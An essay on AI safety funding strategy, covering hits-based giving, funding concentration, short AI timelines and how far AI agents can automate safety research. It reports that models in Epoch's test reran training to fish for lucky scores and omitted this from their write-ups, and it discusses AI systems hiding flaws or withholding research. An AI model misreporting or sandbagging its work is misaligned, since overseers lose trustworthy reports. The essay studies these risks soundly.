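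According to Resolution's launch statement, no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models. A suitable milestone would be for Resolution to change how a developer trains one of these models, or to find an obstacle serious enough to alter a developer's plans. Coefficient Giving could have outside experts judge in mid-2028 whether Resolution has done either. The founders originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, and at least ten times more if the early work goes well. The $160 million could then count as the pilot, provided that somebody sets the test before the next funding request.

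### Betting on a few large successes

Coefficient Giving's willingness to make such grants goes back to *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation. He argued that philanthropy can work like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He thought a funder should be open to a project that is more than 90% likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill, whose early development depended heavily on money from one philanthropist, Katharine McCormick. The approach has spread among AI safety funders. *Our grantmaking process*, by a fund that specialises in the field, compares the fund's methods to those of a venture capital firm or a hedge fund.

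The arithmetic is the same as for Technique B, which has a 10% chance of 80 units. Karnofsky's view also fits the evidence on novelty, since a funder who insists on strong evidence and agreement among experts will rarely support anything new.

However, it is hard to tell a good hits-based funder from a bad one. If each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, a funder who makes 20 independent grants has a 12% chance of getting no hits. That chance falls below 5% only at 29 grants. Safety funders also lack the sale prices that venture capitalists can use to judge their investments, and an organisation can be large, busy and well known without having reduced any risk.

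Comparing grants with investments also ignores the harm a grant can do. An investor can lose no more than the money invested, but a grant for AI research can leave the world worse off than no grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Critics argue that the grant helped build one of the companies now racing to develop the most dangerous systems. Whether or not they are right, a funder who counts failure as zero would overlook that possibility.

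Karnofsky also wrote that he would not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, because the people who know a subject best are often close to one another. This reasoning is fair for a single grant but more worrying for a whole portfolio, since people who talk mostly to each other are likely to share blind spots, and their projects may then fail together.

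Hits-based funders can record forecasts and let outsiders examine the results, but public reviews of past safety grants are rare. The most useful is by Nuño Sempere (2021), who looked at 23 grants the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, many of them for AI safety. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had fallen short or failed, and he found very little information about the other six. He compared each grant with modest expectations for it, so the 11 successes weren't necessarily hits. The review doesn't show how much risk the grants reduced, or what the recipients would have done without them.

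Funders' own accounts are less informative. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) credits funders such as Coefficient Giving, where he works, with a strong record of starting valuable organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. He may well be right, but an insider's list of successes, like a list of famous breakthroughs, leaves out the failures. Coefficient Giving's review of 2024, published under its old name, concluded that it had been too slow to spend on technical safety research, and a funder with that regret is more likely to approve a large grant in six weeks.

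Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. Even if there are 60, that is about $17 million each. Much of their work is creating projects, for instance by looking for people to found an organisation, so their opinions influence which projects are proposed as well as which are funded. Because there are so few grantmakers, a mistake that many of them share could leave a good technique without funding.

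### Where the effort and the money are

Safety research is unevenly spread. In an automated count of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, interpretability made up 28% of the 2,328 papers on safety. Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The count leaves out reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, so control is probably less neglected than the count suggests. In terms of the earlier example, interpretability could be either a crowded Method A or several methods with one name. It includes sparse autoencoders, which disappointed, and natural language autoencoders, which later gave useful results.

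In December 2026, Garg gathered the projects and mentors listed by four programmes that train new safety researchers (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and sorted them by theme for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg treats each project as a bet by the senior researcher who offers it. Funders can use these counts to spot crowding early, because people often keep working on whatever they trained in. The counts are less useful for judging whether the bets are independent, since twenty projects on twenty themes can all depend on the assumption that future models will reason in readable text.

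*A genealogy of AI safety* traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 through 323 documented events, and finds that funding and attention rarely coincide. One tends to trail the other by years, and neither reliably comes first. A funder who waits for a direction to become popular may therefore find it already crowded.

The money comes from a narrow source. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. When Berger gave the figure in September, it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic did in November. If groups that investigate AI companies rely on donors whose fortunes are in AI, independent scrutiny of those companies depends on their share prices. Stan's example is Redwood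 Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Varied projects could also fail together if a crash in the value of AI companies cut their funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's older donors are heavily exposed to AI as well. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. That may be true of emergency work on the next model, but a theory group three years into a five-year project would still have salaries to pay. A funder could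 protect the group by setting aside the whole sum, in something other than AI shares, when it makes the grant.

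## How short deadlines and automated research change the value of early work

Some forecasters now expect AI systems to outdo the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, a theory group with five years of salaries set aside may have less time than that to be useful. A funder who agrees with them may want to pay only for methods that already work.

### The argument from a deadline

The case against early-stage work has four premises:

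1. AI systems that outdo the best human researchers will probably arrive within a year or two.
2. A safety technique has to be ready by then to do much good.
3. Most immature techniques won't be ready.
4. Money spent on them can't also pay for techniques that help now.

If all four hold, early work is worth less than it would be if AI were developing more slowly, and some of it isn't worth funding.

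The main support for the first premise comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

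The group's view has changed quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. They had good reason to revise their dates, but the dates moved by a year in three months and could move again.

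Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before he changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. He distrusts polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. By his calculation, even a factor of seven would mean that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI researchers' answers about similar trade-offs imply a factor of about 1.3.

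Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research. A system could become superhuman at AI research and still take years to master other work, because data is lacking or the results are hard to score. This seems right, and it matters to a safety funder because only some safety research closely resembles ordinary AI research.

The second premise is also less certain than it sounds. A technique that is a year late can still help with later systems if people can still use it. The premise holds firmly only for someone who expects the first such systems to escape control or to determine how developers build all later ones.

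### What a deadline does to the numbers

In the earlier example, spending $10 million on the reliable technique A bought 10 units of benefit. Spending $1 million on an error-prone pilot of technique B, then the rest on whichever technique the result favoured, was worth 13.06 units, with 6.4 from B and 6.66 from A.

Let d be the probability that B, if it works, is ready in time. The plan is now worth

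6.4d + 6.66,

which beats the 10 units from A alone only if d is above about 0.52. A perfect pilot would make the plan worth 8d + 8.1, and d would have to be only about 0.24. A more accurate test therefore makes it reasonable to gamble on a tighter schedule, unless the test is so slow that it lowers d itself.

Suppose B will be ready at the end of 2027, and the deadline is the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues then put d between 0.35 and 0.65. At 0.65, the plan with the error-prone pilot is worth 10.8 units, so the funder should buy the pilot. At 0.35, the funder can get no more than 9 units after paying for the pilot. So people who broadly agree that AI is coming very soon could disagree about whether to buy it.

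The calculation assumes that A pays off before the deadline. If A does so only with probability a, the funder should compare d ÷ a with 0.52, so a deadline that halves both techniques' chances doesn't change the choice between them.

The value of early work also depends on how much good it would do in each kind of future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the probability of each timeline against the impact a strategy would have in it. Suppose d is 0.35, but every unit of benefit from either technique counts double if AI arrives late, perhaps because people have more time to use it. The plans with and without the pilot then have almost the same value, about 13.5. If each unit instead counts for less when AI arrives late, because many more people will be working on safety by then, the case for B gets weaker.

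### Could AI finish what people start?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that slow research is still worth doing even though AI might arrive soon. People don't have to finish a technique themselves, but they do have to understand it well enough to tell a future AI system what to work on. Without this partial work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. He was thinking especially of agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent should reason and choose, which people might need decades to make useful without AI's help.

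His argument adds a second way for B to arrive in time. Let h be the chance that AI systems complete B if people don't manage it. The total chance is then

d + (1 − d) × h.

If d is 0.35, the error-prone pilot becomes worth funding once h exceeds about 0.26. But h should include only the difference the early work makes. If AI systems would have a 40% chance of completing B with no help and a 50% chance with people's notes, the notes add 10 percentage points, which is too little to justify the pilot.

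Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that somebody also has to assign AI systems to the work. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a research direction, the company's AI systems probably won't pursue it. He concluded that researchers should now concentrate on making their ideas credible, and put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter little because outsiders could use publicly available models. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies would still control most of the computing power. Wentworth's argument is stronger for a theorist, who may need only a good public model, than for a team that has to train large models.

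Another critic on the forum, Charbel-Raphaël, estimated that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. His figure is a guess, but a tenfold drop from certainty would leave a technique with a 0.1 chance of mattering in time, far below the 0.52 that the error-prone pilot requires. He also warned that half-finished work could steer AI systems towards bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will keep its value.

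Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, is betting heavily on automated research and gives a further reason to do theory now. AI systems can produce far more ideas and experiments than people can follow up, so people need ways to screen out false progress, and theory offers one besides experiment. Resolution's founders think a proof is worth a thousand experiments and "even a pseudo-proof is worth ...".

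To see how much a second filter could help, suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. About 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones get through, so 8% of the survivors are good. A theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would leave about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones, raising the share of good ideas to 45%. But if the theoretical check and the experiment depend on the same false assumption, the check will pass many of the same bad ideas.

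### What AI researchers can do so far

The weight Nesov's argument deserves depends partly on whether AI systems can carry research forward. Several tests from 2026 bear on this, and their results seem to conflict at first.

The most encouraging result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests judgement about experiments. *TasteVal* has eight research tasks, ranging from selecting training data to making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a second AI model, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard.

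Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each researcher used the chip. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

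Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks evidently rewarded combining and adjusting known methods skilfully.

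AI did much worse on a test that required inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a starting method and 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. The test covers only one invention, but two newer models also failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

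Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. But the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

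The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. The human graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but the agents raised many of the graders' main criticisms when reviewing their own work.

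The same model, Opus 4.8, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal, where it had a clear score to improve, but it produced a plainly unpublishable paper when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This suggests that the kind of task explains much of the difference. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), based on a system that chose its own questions and wrote five papers, also concludes that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

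All of these results will soon be out of date. Companies have released stronger models since, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Faster progress brings the deadline closer, which lowers d, but it also makes AI systems better able to finish the work, which may raise h.

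### Why checking may be the bottleneck

AI systems that could do good safety research would still help only if people could recognise it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a clear measurement has improved.
- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its predictions come true or whether the mathematics is correct.
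- In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal proofs to rely on, and mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

Work on the lying detector includes all three kinds of work. Raising its score from 80% to 83% is number-go-up work. Finding out whether it responds to lying or to disobedience is normal science. A third question is whether we can learn much about a future system that deceives for its own reasons by studying small models that researchers trained to lie. This question is partly conceptual, because no such system is available for comparison.

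Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the first two kinds. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He also thinks automated researchers could use this research to test and improve methods for checking the rest. He is less confident about conceptual work. He notes that alignment is a young field, with few good examples for AI systems to learn from and few experts to correct them.

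In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems could mislead people about whether a new model is safe even without intending to sabotage research. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so training removes the kinds of mistakes that reviewers reliably catch and leaves the kinds they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

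Combining many results into one judgement can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Papers by copies of one AI model are likely to share more assumptions than papers by ten separate teams, possibly without anyone knowing which ones.

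Human researchers make shared mistakes too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until later experiments and theory corrected them. In AI safety, however, developers may discover their mistake only after they have released a dangerous system. The argument doesn't establish how common such hidden mistakes will be. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, takes the argument seriously enough that Resolution says it isn't confident automation will work in time, even though its plans rely on it.

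The recent tests give mixed evidence about honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by their agents to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the data didn't support. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A funder who read only the write-ups could have accepted a method that did almost nothing.

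An AI system can also make a good technique look bad. On one of the two questions Kirgis and colleagues set, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The human grader called this "a huge leap". Carlsmith adds that a scheming AI system might withhold good research.

If an AI system ran the pilot for technique B, it might likewise report that a working technique had failed. Suppose weak testing, deliberate or not, reduced the pilot's chance of recognising a working B from 80% to 50%. The plan would then be worth 4d + 6.93, and d would have to exceed about 0.77 to justify the pilot. A funder who uses AI systems to decide which young techniques to drop could guard against this by having a person, or a second model from another company, repeat a sample of the failed tests. The funder could also include a few techniques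 already known to work, to check whether the model recognises them.

### Which early work gains and which loses

If AI systems soon take over much of the research, trustworthy tests will gain the most value. Agents are already good at improving a score, so a test that measures the right thing would let them do useful safety work almost at once, and a bad test would misdirect them just as fast. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, and audits in which outsiders plant a known fault, are immature work on such tests. Their value depends on whether the models involved resemble the systems people will eventually need to check.

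Methods for checking AI research become more valuable for a similar reason. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would measure how often the checkers fail. Debate could also become more valuable if it helps people judge research that they could not evaluate alone. But Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions don't deal properly with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions, so debate gains value only if researchers can fix that.

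Theory becomes more valuable if it produces something that people can hand over to AI systems and later check, such as a precise definition, a conjecture or a list of failed approaches with the reasons they failed. A theorem about debate that would take people five years to prove may be a good candidate, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. A loose argument about what a superintelligent system would want is a poor candidate, because AI systems could extend it at great length and people would have little way of knowing whether the result was any better.

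Manual engineering loses value because agents can already do much of it cheaply. The hypothetical detector team should probably not spend its year building software to run on larger models if an agent could build the same software next spring. Small improvements to an established score also lose value. In both cases the technique may still have promise, but researchers would give up less by waiting than by doing the work now.

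Research programmes that are useful only once finished lose the most value, especially if few experts can judge their progress. A slow study can be an exception if AI can't speed it up. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, where scientists have to follow people for years whatever tools they have. Safety researchers might likewise start recording now how people's trust in AI advice changes over several years, provided the first year of data would be useful on its own.

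These judgements assume that AI soon becomes good at research, that developers let it work on safety and that people remain able to act on what it finds. If the 2027 forecasts are several years too early, a funder who had cancelled every slow programme would have lost people who are hard to replace. If AI arrives on time but is no better at conceptual work than it is now, the funder will need those people even more. A funder with real doubt about the date therefore has reason to keep some slow programmes running at a modest size, and to ask each for written work that someone else could continue.

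Funders can test whether AI systems are able to continue such work. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from finished research projects and measuring how well they carry on, compared with people. A funder could add a second group of agents that receives only the research question, then ask the original researchers to grade both sets of results without knowing which agents had the notes. The difference between the groups would be a first estimate of how much h depends on the early work. If the notes make no difference on several projects, Nesov's argument gives the funder little reason to pay for more such notes.
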